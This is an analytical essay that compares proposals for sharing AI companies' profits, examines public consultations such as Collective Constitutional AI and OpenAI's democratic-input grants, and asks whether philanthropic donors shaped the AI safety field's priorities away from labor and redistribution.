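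Of the companies' promises, this one gives ordinary people the most direct ownership, because children receive the shares themselves and no foundation decides who deserves them. But two shares at the October price are worth $292, and if all 73 million children got them, they would own only around 1% of SpaceX. The company's half also comes from new shares, so all its shareholders, including pension savers, bear that cost. Children get the same gift regardless of family wealth, and workers without children get nothing.

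### How the plans compare with a tax

| Plan | Binding or revocable | Who decides how to use the money | Who receives it | When it pays | Does ownership change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary profit tax | Binding until lawmakers change it | Elected government | Whoever the budget serves | Every profitable year | No |
| Windfall Clause | Binding once a company signs | Distributors under the contract | Possibly people worldwide | Only at enormous profits | No, in the cash version |
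| OpenAI's profit cap | OpenAI ended it in 2025 | The nonprofit's board | Causes the board chose | After investors reached their limits | No |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | Foundation owns it, but grants are voluntary | The Foundation's board | Mostly nonprofits and researchers | When the board chooses | Yes, to a foundation |
| Altman's levy | Binding if it became law | Each adult citizen | Adult citizens | Every year | Yes, to citizens |
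| Universal basic compute | Not specified | Each recipient | Everyone | Not specified | No |
| Anthropic's fund | Needs stockholders' approval | Anthropic, details to come | Nonprofits or selected groups | Not announced | No, since Anthropic owns the fund |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | Non-binding | Each founder | Causes the founders choose | Not announced | Yes, if they give shares |
| SpaceX shares | A public promise | The child's account holder | Children with active accounts | December 2026 and June 2027 | Yes, about 1% |

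One advantage of a tax over any voluntary plan is that it applies to companies that don't want to share. If Anthropic gives up 5% of its shares and a competitor gives up nothing, investors may prefer the competitor. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving charities a special class of shares so that a company that signs the Clause can still raise new money. They concede that the Clause may not be worth pursuing if it can't avoid putting signatories at a disadvantage.

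Taxes also have weaknesses. A legislature can repeal a tax as easily as OpenAI dropped its profit cap, though it has to do so in public and its members face voters afterwards. Most tax revenue is also spent in the country that collects it. If an American company automated call centers in the Philippines, a US profit tax would not help the Filipinos who lost their jobs, but a fund under the Windfall Clause could pay them. Donors who care most about the global poor therefore have a principled reason to favor such a fund.

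### Too late, or a first step toward law

In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, Saffron Huang and Sam Manning made the most thorough case against the Windfall Clause. They object that the Clause takes effect only after wealth has become extremely concentrated, when the company would be powerful enough to change or ignore the agreement. They compare such a company with the Bell telephone system, whose revenue peaked in the 1970s at under 2% of US output, or about 0.4% of the world's. The US government broke Bell up, and Huang and Manning think governments would probably do the same to a much larger AI company before the Clause paid out much.

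Critics of these plans want people to have a share in AI before the large profits arrive. Their proposals include more bargaining power for people whose labor goes into AI, pooled computing power for poorer countries, and tools that help workers do more instead of replacing them. *Democratising AI* (2023) argues that the profits should be shared because generative AI makes money from centuries of human writing and art.

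Under the Clause, a company with profits equal to 10% of world output would give away about 18% of those profits. Huang and Manning mistakenly put the figure at about 1.81%, which is the payment as a share of world output. Their main objection still holds, because the company would keep control of its AI and more than four-fifths of its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that their plan shares the money from AI but leaves control in private hands.

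*The Windfall Clause* responds to proposals to simply tax the windfall by arguing that a voluntary promise can come sooner, since it needs only a few companies to agree, while a large new tax needs a political majority. The paper supports taxation, expresses hope that the Clause will lead to wider discussion of it, and would let a well-designed tax replace the Clause. Voluntary commitments can become law, as companies' safety commitments did under California's SB 53. But a tax on profits would cost companies far more than publishing safety plans, so they would probably fight it harder.

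The Clause could also make a tax less likely. O'Keefe and colleagues tell companies that without it, mass unemployment and concentrated wealth might produce "immense political pressure" to tax or seize their assets. If the Clause replaced a tax, they add, the company would improve its reputation at no extra cost. Giridharadas warns that giving can calm public anger and prevent public action. The Clause could instead lead to a law, but OpenAI's profit cap is a bad precedent for those who hope it will, because the company removed the cap before any legislature had replaced it.

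A company could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance to let a public program replace its own. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest an independent body that would judge whether a new tax is good enough to replace a company's obligations. Anthropic hasn't yet published the rules of its fund, so it could still promise to transfer the shares to a public wealth fund if Congress created one.

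## Public input and democratic control over AI

Owning shares in AI companies doesn't necessarily give people a say in what the companies do. Every American could receive a dividend from a public wealth fund and still have no vote on whether those companies release a dangerous model or sell software that times warehouse workers' breaks. The donors' critics want the public to have that kind of vote. AI companies usually mean something else when they say they are making AI democratic.

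### Four meanings of "democratic"

People use "democratic AI" to mean at least four things:

1. Wider use, when more people can run AI systems or build their own.
2. Public consultation, when a company or government asks people what they want and then makes the decision itself.
3. Public authority, when citizens or their representatives make a decision that developers have to obey.
4. Public ownership, when the public owns computing power, a model or shares in a company.

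When technologists talk about democratizing AI, they mostly mean wider use. Microsoft, for example, once promised to democratize AI by putting it into every application on every device. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) looked at machine learning papers that claim to democratize something. The goals stated in those papers were mainly access and use, though 75% of the papers stated no goal.

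*Democratising AI* divides the democratisation of AI into use, development, profits and governance. The governance category includes both surveys that a company can ignore and laws that it must obey, and this difference matters a great deal to the critics.

Wider access to an AI model can make it harder for the public to control. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but somebody leaked them within a week. After that, a legislature would have had no practical way to recall the model. *Democratising AI* argues that public decisions should come before access, because citizens may want to keep some tools restricted, such as drug-discovery software that can also find new poisons.

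### OpenAI's ten experiments

In May 2023 OpenAI's non-profit offered ten grants of $100,000 each for new ways to decide what rules AI should follow. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and decides on an outcome. But OpenAI did not intend the results to be binding, "at least for now". The program was therefore a consultation, and it did not meet OpenAI's own definition because the participants would not decide the outcome.

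Each team had to involve at least 500 people, so the grants paid at most $200 per participant. OpenAI suggested questions such as when a chatbot should give medical advice and how it should describe the views of public figures. OpenAI acknowledged that the public could also deliberate about AI's economic impact and who should benefit from it, but limited the grants to model behavior because it could test recommendations about behavior by changing a model. The grants therefore excluded most of the questions that the donors' critics want the public to decide.

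OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 applicants from 113 countries competed for its grants. One team had Americans draft guidelines on divisive subjects, including vaccine information, and every guideline won over 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents. People who disagree about politics can evidently agree on rules for a chatbot. But a few people in each session thought it was always wrong to stop an AI from answering certain questions, and the majority outvoted them.

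Other results make it harder to treat a single consultation as a mandate. Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, which would skew the results in the industry's favor. A team from the Philippine news site Rappler had trouble transcribing discussions in Tagalog and other local languages because speech recognition tools handled those languages poorly.

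OpenAI then set up a team to use public input in its own models. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts. OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, and disagreed most about political speech, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

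OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes, and its internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Participants had no chance to check the final proposals. OpenAI wrote that changes to its most basic rules were less likely to pass, and that such an automated process might not provide enough legitimacy. The 80% figure is also weaker evidence of public support than it seems. Participants could choose only among answers OpenAI had prepared for prompts it had selected, so they could not say that schools shouldn't use the product at all.

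### A constitution from the public

Anthropic's experiment went further, because the company trained a model on rules the public wrote. Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, starts from a list of principles called a constitution. A grading model compares two answers to a prompt and picks the one that fits a principle better, and training then makes the AI more likely to give such answers. Anthropic's employees normally write or choose the principles. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which develops ways for the public to influence AI, tried using principles from the public instead.

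For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the survey company did not track. They accepted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because participants in earlier trials had been confused and written off-topic statements. This screening made the process easier to run, but it excluded people who had never heard of ChatGPT, even though their employers might use AI to set their hours.

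Participants voted on short statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", on an online platform called Polis. After 30 votes they could add their own statements. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators from the Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicate, offensive, irrelevant and technically impossible statements, which left 275. They also removed a proposal to keep AI away from people with criminal records. A demand that Anthropic share its profits would presumably have been off-topic too, since the website asked for rules for a chatbot.

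Software then sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, and gave each statement a score:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

If 95% of group A and 80% of group B agreed with a statement, its score would be 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, above the cutoff of 0.723, and it would enter the constitution. If everyone in group A but only 60% of group B agreed, the score would be 0.60 and the statement would fail. Group A had 708 members and group B had 386 in the raw data, so the second statement would have failed even though about 86% of all participants supported it.

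*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The formula partly avoids this, because the larger group can't simply outvote the smaller one. But it does not protect a minority whose members are spread across both groups. If deaf people made up 5% of each group and all opposed a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would score 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 and pass easily.

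The researchers chose a cutoff that would give the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own, so that the two would be comparable. Participants had no say in the cutoff. Requiring consensus also removed the most political disagreements. The constitution excluded both a statement that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. A process like this will find the rules most people can accept but avoid disputes over who should give something up.

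### What changed in the model, and what did not

The public and staff-written constitutions shared roughly half their ideas. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

Both models scored about 72% on a test of general knowledge and 85% on school mathematics. In another test, the public version showed less bias on all nine kinds of stereotype. Raters found the two about equally helpful and the staff-written version slightly more harmless, though that difference was barely statistically significant. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public version explained why it was real, while the other declined to answer. The researchers had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its constitution.

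Anthropic kept every important decision for itself. *Collective Constitutional AI*, the company's own account, says that Anthropic used small models to save time and computing power, and that Claude, its commercial model, still relied on the constitution its employees had put together. Anthropic could adopt as much or as little of the public's version as it liked. It later published a new constitution for Claude, which it describes as its "vision for Claude's values and behavior".

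The experiment is good evidence that members of the public can write rules that work in a model. But none of those rules required a major sacrifice from Anthropic, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the company would respond to one that did. Anthropic's researchers also doubted that they could have trained the models without close help from the method's inventors. A public body that wanted to write its own constitution for an AI would probably have to ask a company to build the model.

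### Assemblies and forums in 2025 and 2026

A citizens' assembly gives people more time and information than an online vote. Organizers choose participants by lot so that the group resembles the population, let them question experts, and ask them to agree on recommendations. *Democratising AI* argues that such a group has a better claim to speak for the public than volunteers do. Several such groups, most of them small, have recently discussed AI.

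| Process | Organizer | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury on AI in Irish health care, late 2024 | IPPOSI, a platform for patient groups, science and industry | 24 | A call for strong legislation |
| Assembly in French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025 | EPFL AI Center with the University of Geneva | 40 | 20 proposals |
| Forum on AI agents, November 2025 | Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab with Meta, Microsoft and four other companies | 503 | Feedback for companies |
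| European panel on democratic resilience, 2026 | European Commission | About 150 | 23 recommendations, with AI as one of several subjects |

All four are consultations. The Irish jurors wanted binding rules, as The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports, but only a legislature could pass them. Two universities backed the Swiss assembly described in EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), but they have no power over developers. The European Commission has power over developers, but it promised only that the panel's proposals would "inform" its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*.

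The forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, came closest to the companies that make the decisions. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* says the forum put everyday people "at the center of decisions" about agents. But Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes the participants' contribution as "considered feedback" and lists two guiding questions: how people should use agents, and where users see the most value in them. Both questions assume that companies will sell agents. A call center worker might first have wanted to discuss whether employers should be allowed to replace workers with agents.

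The Collective Intelligence Project also took part in that effort and runs regular online discussions with people around the world. Its *Global Dialogues* page describes sessions of 15 to 60 minutes, in which AI companies and governments supply some of the questions. The group says companies and governments have already used its work. Yet it concedes in its year in review, *Democracy and AI*, that oversight of AI exists in principle but "usable leverage remains limited".

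Some of these efforts have mainly led to calls for more of them. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended a national citizens' assembly on AI in its first interim report (Irish Legal News, *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*) and again in June 2026 (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In Edinburgh, 99 people attended a one-day event in spring 2026, and the resulting report also calls for better democratic oversight (summarized in University of Edinburgh, *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*).

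Kris Rose, who worked on Meta's public forums, is more hopeful in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026). He admits that companies and governments could easily keep the early experiments away from their real decisions, but he thinks public anger now makes that risky. He points to newer projects in Utah, California and Snohomish County, Washington. He also cites Taiwan, where trust in government rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 as officials introduced digital tools for public debate. Taiwan also elected a different party and handled the start of the pandemic well in those years, so the tools probably explain only part of the rise.

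*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) treats Meta's forums and Anthropic's constitution as first steps and proposes a scale of "democracy levels" to measure how far an organization has gone toward democratic control. A company could go further by promising to adopt any rule that wins two-thirds support in an assembly, or by letting the assembly delay a launch. Either commitment would move a project from consultation toward public authority, if someone could enforce it.

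### Proposals that would transfer power

Public AI infrastructure is a form of public ownership. A government might own data centers and let universities, hospitals and small companies use them. French government money helped more than 1,000 volunteer developers build BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. BLOOM is closer to wider use than to public ownership, since paying for it didn't give French citizens a vote on how it behaves. California's planned computing cluster, CalCompute, would be closer to public ownership, and two AI safety groups sponsored the law that set up the planning for it. A public cluster would help with the problem Anthropic's researchers described, because a public body with its own engineers and computers could train models itself. But it would not give the public control over private AI companies.

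Worker representation would be public authority on a smaller scale if the workers' decisions were binding. Board seats may not be enough, because if employees elect four of twelve directors, the other eight can outvote them. A right to veto particular uses of AI would give workers more power over the decisions that affect them most.

Money for this work is easier to find outside the largest AI safety donors. The British group Connected by Data names worker power as a major focus of its year in its *Annual Report 2025–26*. The European AI & Society Fund, which pools money from 17 funding partners, supports 60 organizations, more than half of them concerned with social and environmental justice, according to its *Annual report 2025*. Its *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* reports 325 proposals and €2.4 million in new funding in 2025. Even if all of that money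 had gone to worker representation, it would be less than 1% of what Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and field-building that year. Anthropic's research fund may pay for trials of AI designed with workers' organizations, though such trials don't give workers a veto.

Licensing would let a legislature, or an agency that answers to it, decide whether a developer may sell or even train a model. *Democratising AI* mentions the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves new medicines, as a possible template for an AI regulator. In Britain, a parliamentary committee on human rights has called for an AI law and a dedicated regulator, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. Among the donors, Tallinn comes closest to supporting licensing. He has called for veto committees and, according to Manifund, certification of data centers. But a veto committee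 is democratic only if the public can choose or remove its members, and if safety researchers appointed one another, power would pass from companies to experts.

Public shareholding would bring in money, but control depends on who votes the shares. Under Altman's proposed levy, the public would own about 22% of a large company after ten years if nobody sold. If that stake were divided among 250 million adults, no one's holding would be big enough to matter at a shareholders' meeting. A public fund that voted all the shares together could have real influence, but people would then need some control over the fund. The Windfall Clause and Anthropic's public benefit fund would both share money but not voting rights.

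The donors have given more support to collecting opinions than to any of these transfers of power. Tallinn's Fairness and Freedom tracks have funded a few groups that design public input processes, mostly with small grants. Manifund also lists Divya Siddarth, who helped lead the experiment with Anthropic, on the OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience staff, so one of the richest funders has somebody who knows how to run a large public process. A report summarized by the Social Science Research Council urges funders to pay for local assemblies on AI and for the institutions that would connect them to decision-makers. Most of the experiments have lacked those connections.

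### Objections to consultation and to public control

Critics of consultation fear that it makes a company's decisions look legitimate without changing them. OpenAI itself warned applicants about "participation washing", or inviting people to take part mainly for appearances. A company might let the public decide how politely its chatbot refuses a request, then cite that process to defend automating call centers, which the public had no say in.

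The companies can reply that even non-binding advice has changed some of their rules, and that publishing the results lets outsiders see which requests they rejected. Two of the teams OpenAI funded found that people who took part became more confident that the public could help guide AI. That confidence might lead participants to demand binding power or to feel satisfied with having been heard.

One problem with public authority is that it is slow. The Irish jury met over about four months to discuss a single sector, and the European panel took three months to produce non-binding recommendations. A company can release a new model in that time. An assembly would do better with questions that stay the same from one model to the next, such as whether employers may use AI to monitor their staff, and a permanent regulator could handle individual releases.

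Defenders of expert control also doubt that ordinary people know enough, and the confused answers in Anthropic's trials give them some evidence. But those participants answered an online survey, whereas members of an assembly can question experts for days. Rose suggests letting the public set priorities and having experts carry them out. This works well when the two tasks are easy to separate, but less well for a question like how much risk of a catastrophe is acceptable, because the experts who estimate the risk can largely determine the answer.

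The most serious danger is that "the public" will in practice mean whichever government is in power. A state that licensed AI companies, held their shares and owned the largest data centers could protect its own investments from competition or use the models to watch its opponents. People who worry about AI-enabled coups have good reason to oppose putting all that power in one place. Dividing it among a regulator, an independent public fund and the courts would reduce the danger but slow decisions.

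None of these arrangements settles which public should decide. A law passed in Washington could determine how a model behaves in Nairobi, where people can't vote for Congress. Anthropic's public constitution came entirely from Americans, and OpenAI's survey of 19 countries required participants to read English. *Democratising AI* suggests choosing people by lot from the whole world for questions that cross borders. Such an assembly could advise governments and companies, but it could bind them only if they agreed.

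## Whether donors caused the pattern

Donors can shape a field by selection, when they choose whom to fund among people whose views are already settled, or by steering, when their money changes what people propose, study or say in public. Selection alone can transform a field, since salaried researchers publish more than unsalaried ones. Steering is the more serious charge, because it would mean that donors' money had partly produced the field's agreement about what matters.

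Neither of these requires self-interest. Karnofsky's 2016 ranking, which put automation below catastrophe, is a written record of how the outlook of the donors' advisers affected their priorities. No comparable record shows that the donors wanted to protect their wealth, but people rarely write such motives down, so the lack of one proves little.

### Researchers, applicants and rival funders

The field favored technical answers and was interested in superintelligence before the donor money arrived. The organization now called MIRI turned to AI risk in 2005. By 2013, two years before Tuna and Moskovitz's first AI grant, it was treating AI risk as a problem in formal mathematics.

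This explains where the agenda came from but not why it grew much faster than others. Economists were also studying automation and inequality in 2005, but nobody offered them hundreds of millions of dollars to study advanced AI.

The timing of grants suggests that donors followed researchers into some subjects and led them into others. By one count, papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, while grants specifically for it totaled only about $1 million. Those grants can't have drawn many researchers to the subject, although AI companies and general grants paid for much of the work. Governance grants rose from about $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, and the money grew before the publications did. Donors who could build up governance research could presumably have done the same for research on labor.

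Perhaps donors would have funded work on redistribution and democracy if more people had asked. The application counts for Tallinn's fund, SFF, give this explanation some support. The company that administers the fund published them in reply to *SFF is very suboptimal*, a complaint by one of the 2026 evaluators. SFF recommended 88 grants from about 120 proposals in 2025 (roughly 73%) and 115 from about 200 in 2026 (roughly 58%). Only about 32 proposals on any subject failed in 2025, so SFF can't have turned away a large number of labor groups at that stage.

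The counts leave out everyone who gave up before applying, and according to the complaint, the application is unusually long and deters some promising projects. A group that already knows the fund's evaluators has more reason to spend a week on the form than a union local that has never heard of them. When funders have asked for work on jobs, people have applied, including 300 applicants to Schmidt Sciences.

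The presence of other foundations working on inequality is a weaker explanation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says it added separate rounds in 2026 for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with $2–4 million for each. Climate philanthropy was already worth billions of dollars a year. If SFF had excluded inequality because other foundations already funded it, it should have excluded climate too, although SFF has never promised to follow Coefficient's three-part test.

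### Charity law and the end of a small fund

Legal limits did affect the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which the Centre for Effective Altruism ran from 2017 until August 2026. The fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, many of them to individuals and new projects. In *Closing the LTFF*, one of the fund's managers writes that most grants caused the Centre no trouble, but many of the most exciting ones took up a disproportionate amount of its time and created legal or reputational risk. These included grants to individuals, to for-profit companies, and to work close to policy and non-partisan advocacy.

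The manager gradually stopped considering some grants because of these difficulties and thought other managers had similar preferences. A list of rejected applications might not reveal this, because a manager who expects trouble with the lawyers may never encourage an application. But the pressure came from the host organization's legal and reputational worries, not from a donor's wishes, and the post doesn't mention redistribution.

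Charity law can't explain much of the wider pattern. A charity may study who gains from AI, survey laid-off workers or run a citizens' assembly without approaching the limits on lobbying. Tuna and Moskovitz lawfully supported community organizers in the Fed Up campaign. Donors can pay for more lobbying through a 501(c)(4).

Some of the LTFF's managers have moved to Lightcone Commons, a new grant process with fewer legal limits. Tallinn and Moskovitz both help fund it, and it can direct money to individuals, companies and 501(c)(4) groups. It expected to grant about $45 million in its first round, according to Manifund, but had not published a list of recipients by November 1, 2026. Several of its evaluators come from the same circle as before, so the outlook will be much the same. If labor groups are still missing from the list, legal limits probably weren't what kept them out.

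### Good Ventures and the political right

The clearest known case of the donors limiting their advisers involves conservative advocacy. Around the end of 2024, Muehlhauser wrote that Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy it didn't think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He called the boundaries fuzzy and said they might shift. He added that his team regularly recommended right-of-center work to other donors, and that Good Ventures still funded many people who dealt with Republicans, including the Horizon fellows.

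So the donors sometimes set political limits on grants, regardless of what their advisers think those grants would achieve. But this limit applied to the side of American politics least likely to want higher taxes on capital or stronger unions, so if it affected the balance of grants at all, it moved money away from opponents of redistribution. There is also no sign that labor or redistribution was among the sub-causes that Good Ventures dropped in 2024.

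The exchange that followed is more useful to the critics than the limit itself. A critic from within the field claimed that founders would avoid starting groups that the biggest donor might not fund. Muehlhauser replied that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for right-of-center work on catastrophic risk, but that his team had found only a few good enough proposals after years of searching. The critic answered that the people who could have written better proposals never came to Muehlhauser's attention, partly because of earlier choices by Good Ventures and its advisers.

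Both accounts predict few good applications, so a low number isn't evidence for one over the other. The same is true of labor, where a grantmaker who sees two proposals on collective bargaining in a year may conclude that nobody wants to do the work, while people who do want to do it may have concluded from past grants that applying is pointless.

The critic also thought that Open Philanthropy's staff might come to rate a grant lower when they knew Good Ventures disliked it. Good Ventures was their main client, and repeated disagreement would strain the relationship. If that happened, even the staff would have trouble telling their own judgment from the donors' preferences. Muehlhauser disputed parts of this account, saying that staff often disagreed about which grants to recommend and had never settled the matter by majority vote. Such disagreement makes a party line less likely, but staff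 could still share a sense of what the client will accept.

Whether grantees feel free to speak is just as hard to establish. The critic guessed that publicly attacking Good Ventures or Moskovitz would hurt an applicant's chances. Muehlhauser later posted examples of Open Philanthropy staff and grantees criticizing leading AI companies, then conceded that two of those listed were journalists at a publication Open Philanthropy had never funded. Even a corrected list would not show whether grantees feel free to criticize their donors, because it would cover only criticism of AI companies.

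### SFF's withdrawn grant and its outside panel

On October 3, 2026, three days after announcing its grants for the year, SFF withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, an alignment researcher. In a notice quoted by Manifund, SFF cited public statements it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Wentworth had already received a preliminary grant, but the donors would not pay the rest.

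This shows that SFF's donors will take back promised money because of what a recipient says in public. Other recipients may now be more careful, even on unrelated subjects. But the person who lost the money did technical research, and nothing in the notice connects his statements with wealth, workers or democracy, so the case does not prove that donors suppress economic dissent.

SFF's new procedures matter more because they affect many more applicants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that the company administering SFF's grants can object to a grant that evaluators have recommended and decline to process it. The company is most likely to do so when it thinks a grant could do more harm than good. In 2026, it sent disputed proposals to its outside panel, about one in six of all those submitted. Evaluators initially received messages wrongly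 stating that this panel could approve or veto grants, and the company's chief executive took the blame.

The panel only gives advice, but its members may have conflicts of interest. The company invited organizations that it had worked with or recommended for funding, and it particularly wanted opinions from groups active in the same area as a proposed grant. Those groups know the subject best, but they may also compete with the applicant for money, and the company does not tell evaluators which organization opposed which grant. Newcomers with unfamiliar goals seem most likely to be hurt by this arrangement.

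*SFF is very suboptimal* adds that SFF had tried out eligibility rules meant to exclude a large share of "advocacy" projects. Another evaluator from the same round endorsed the complaint and wrote that SFF had suggested waiting until September, when it would have a final policy, before publishing anything about the issue that worried him most. Advocacy had received a fairly generous 22% of the money in SFF's largest AI grants the year before, so a rule like this would be a real change.

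The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expects its administrator to decline more grants if AI causes more "chaos" in the coming years. That could hurt labor groups, which win partly through strikes and angry campaigns. But no account of the 2026 round identifies a labor or redistribution project that SFF turned down for this reason. The known purpose of such refusals was to avoid inflaming the debate over AI, an objection that would have applied equally to harsh campaigns for an AI pause or a wealth tax.

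The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has also raised the subject of inequality, which a donor trying to avoid it would be unlikely to do. In describing its Fairness Track, SFF warns that AI may help people with advantages "cement their position" while burdening people who are already disadvantaged. It adds that the track is not meant to support left-leaning values in general.

The choice of evaluators may explain why so little labor research followed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Bálint Gyevnár and Irene Solaiman as its 2025 fairness evaluators, and all three work on AI research or policy. Even without instructions on what to fund, evaluators with that background will tend to recognize a good project on biased models more easily than one on warehouse contracts.

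### Tallinn's priorities as a test of self-interest

A donor who wanted only to protect his wealth would not ask governments to restrict the companies that produce it. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits, liability laws, veto committees, off-switches, labeling requirements and certification for data centers. Some of these, such as a label telling users that they are talking to a machine, would cost AI companies very little. But a speed limit could delay a product worth billions, and strict liability could make a company pay for a disaster even if it had been careful.

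But none of them changes who owns AI. Suppose an investor owns 1% of an AI company worth $500 billion, a stake of $5 billion. A speed limit that cuts the company's value by a fifth costs him $1 billion, but he still owns 1% of the company and the public owns nothing. If the government instead takes 2.5% of the company's shares, as Altman once proposed, and gives them to citizens, the investor's stake falls to 0.975% and he loses $125 million, while the public gains shares worth $12.5 billion.

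In this example, the measure that costs the investor eight times as much gives the public no share of the company. Giridharadas's argument concerns what the rich are willing to lose, so Tallinn's support for speed limits is evidence against it. But speed limits don't answer the separate complaint that donors neglect redistribution. Liability comes closer because it moves money from companies to the people they injure, such as a patient harmed by faulty medical software, but it wouldn't compensate a typist replaced by software that worked properly.

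Supporting a law also requires no sacrifice if the law never passes or never works. One critic told Tallinn that his priorities put little or no pressure on AI companies. The critic argued that boards and committees meant to supervise AI developers had repeatedly failed because the developers could restructure or ignore them. Off-switches, in the critic's view, might be a "hidden gift" to companies that went along with the procedures until they no longer needed to. The critic wanted Tallinn to fund coalitions of residents, environmental groups and artists trying to stop data center construction, and suggested that a citizens' assembly might work better than a veto committee because people could rally around its decision if a company ignored it.

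Tallinn thanked the critic, agreed that the list was more than a year old and badly needed an update, and forwarded the comments to the people drafting one. Someone using his proposals as a smokescreen would be unlikely to respond this way, but Tallinn didn't commit to the alternative either. His latest large offer is more technical. According to Manifund, he will put at least $5 million into a prize for AI companies that start inspecting one another's security under independent supervision. Such inspections might well prevent an escape or a theft, but they would give the public no role.

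Tallinn's spending is a better guide than the list, and SFF's grants to MIRI and other campaigners suggest that he means it. But he has said that about half of his giving doesn't appear on SFF's page. Financial stakes in AI companies still make the test less clear, although Coefficient announced in October 2026 that it and Good Ventures would by default donate the equity from their own AI investments to the Against Malaria Foundation, to keep their policy grants independent.

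### When the payer changed

If donors cause a field's choice of topics, the topics should change when the donors change. The collapse of FTX in November 2022 looks like a chance to test this, because its funding stopped within days for reasons unrelated to the merits of the research. The FTX Future Fund had talked of giving about $160 million when it launched. Between February and August 2022, it made at least $18.7 million in identifiable AI safety grants, and perhaps $32 million in all.

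Redwood Research received $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy and $6.6 million from the FTX fund in 2022. In 2023 it received $5.3 million from Open Philanthropy and nothing from FTX, so its income from the two fell by 69%. Redwood kept to the same subject and went on to set out a formal agenda for its research on controlling deceptive AI. That suggests the group had convictions of its own, though grants can last for several years and Redwood may have had savings.

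The comparison is nearly useless for the field as a whole. FTX's money and Open Philanthropy's came from people with similar outlooks, so losing FTX changed the amount of money more than the ideas behind it. OpenAI also released ChatGPT in the month FTX collapsed. Governance grants grew from about $10.3 million in 2022 to $18.4 million in 2023, and the sudden political interest in AI explains that growth much better than the loss of a donor does.

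Government funding offers a more informative comparison because governments answer to voters and have no fortunes to protect. By one count, Britain's AI safety institute and the taskforce that preceded it account for about $159 million since 2023, and the British research agency ARIA for another $74 million. Canada's institute accounts for $36.5 million, the US National Science Foundation for $20 million and Australia's institute for $19.7 million. The total is about $309 million, though the figures mix budgets with grants.

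Governments funded much the same kind of work as private donors. Most of their money went to testing models, making them more reliable and increasing the number of researchers. A newer American program, AI Forge, offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year of research on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance. In 2025 the British and American AI safety institutes dropped "safety" from their names, and the British one replaced it with "security". If the self-interest of the rich explained the preference for technical work, that preference should have been weaker among elected governments.

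But governments chose these subjects with outside involvement, and they may have adopted the donors' agenda when they took on donor-funded experts. Muehlhauser lists the safety institutes among the successes of quiet policy work, and donors had paid many of the people who did that work. Britain's Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million, also takes money from Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Manifund.

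The comparison also depends on which spending is labeled AI safety. A government, unlike a philanthropist, has a labor ministry or statistics office that it will probably ask how AI affects wages, and nobody will record the cost as AI safety. Unless a count includes all public spending on AI and work, governments will appear to prefer technical safety simply because the count covers only the agencies they set up for that purpose.

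Funders with different outlooks support different topics. The foundations behind Humanity AI, some of which also get their money from technology fortunes, have promised to fund projects on work and democracy. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic, whose wealth depends on AI far more directly than Moskovitz's does, have promised hundreds of millions of dollars for economic research. Among these funders, beliefs about AI seem to predict grants better than financial stakes in it do. This comparison covers only a handful of organizations, and some of the promises are only a few months old.

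### Records that could separate selection from steering

A full list of applications, with the rejected ones included and each sorted by subject, would help most. Suppose ten of SFF's 200 proposals in 2026 had concerned labor. At the overall success rate of 57.5%, about six should have received money. If every proposal had the same independent chance, the probability that one or none of the ten would succeed is:

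0.425^10 + 10 × 0.575 × 0.425^9 ≈ 0.003

A result like that would therefore be very unlikely to come from luck, though the labor proposals might still have been worse. Independent reviewers could check this by scoring a sample of proposals without knowing which had won. If there were no labor proposals at all, the explanation would have to be something that happened before selection, such as who heard about the fund and who thought it worth applying.

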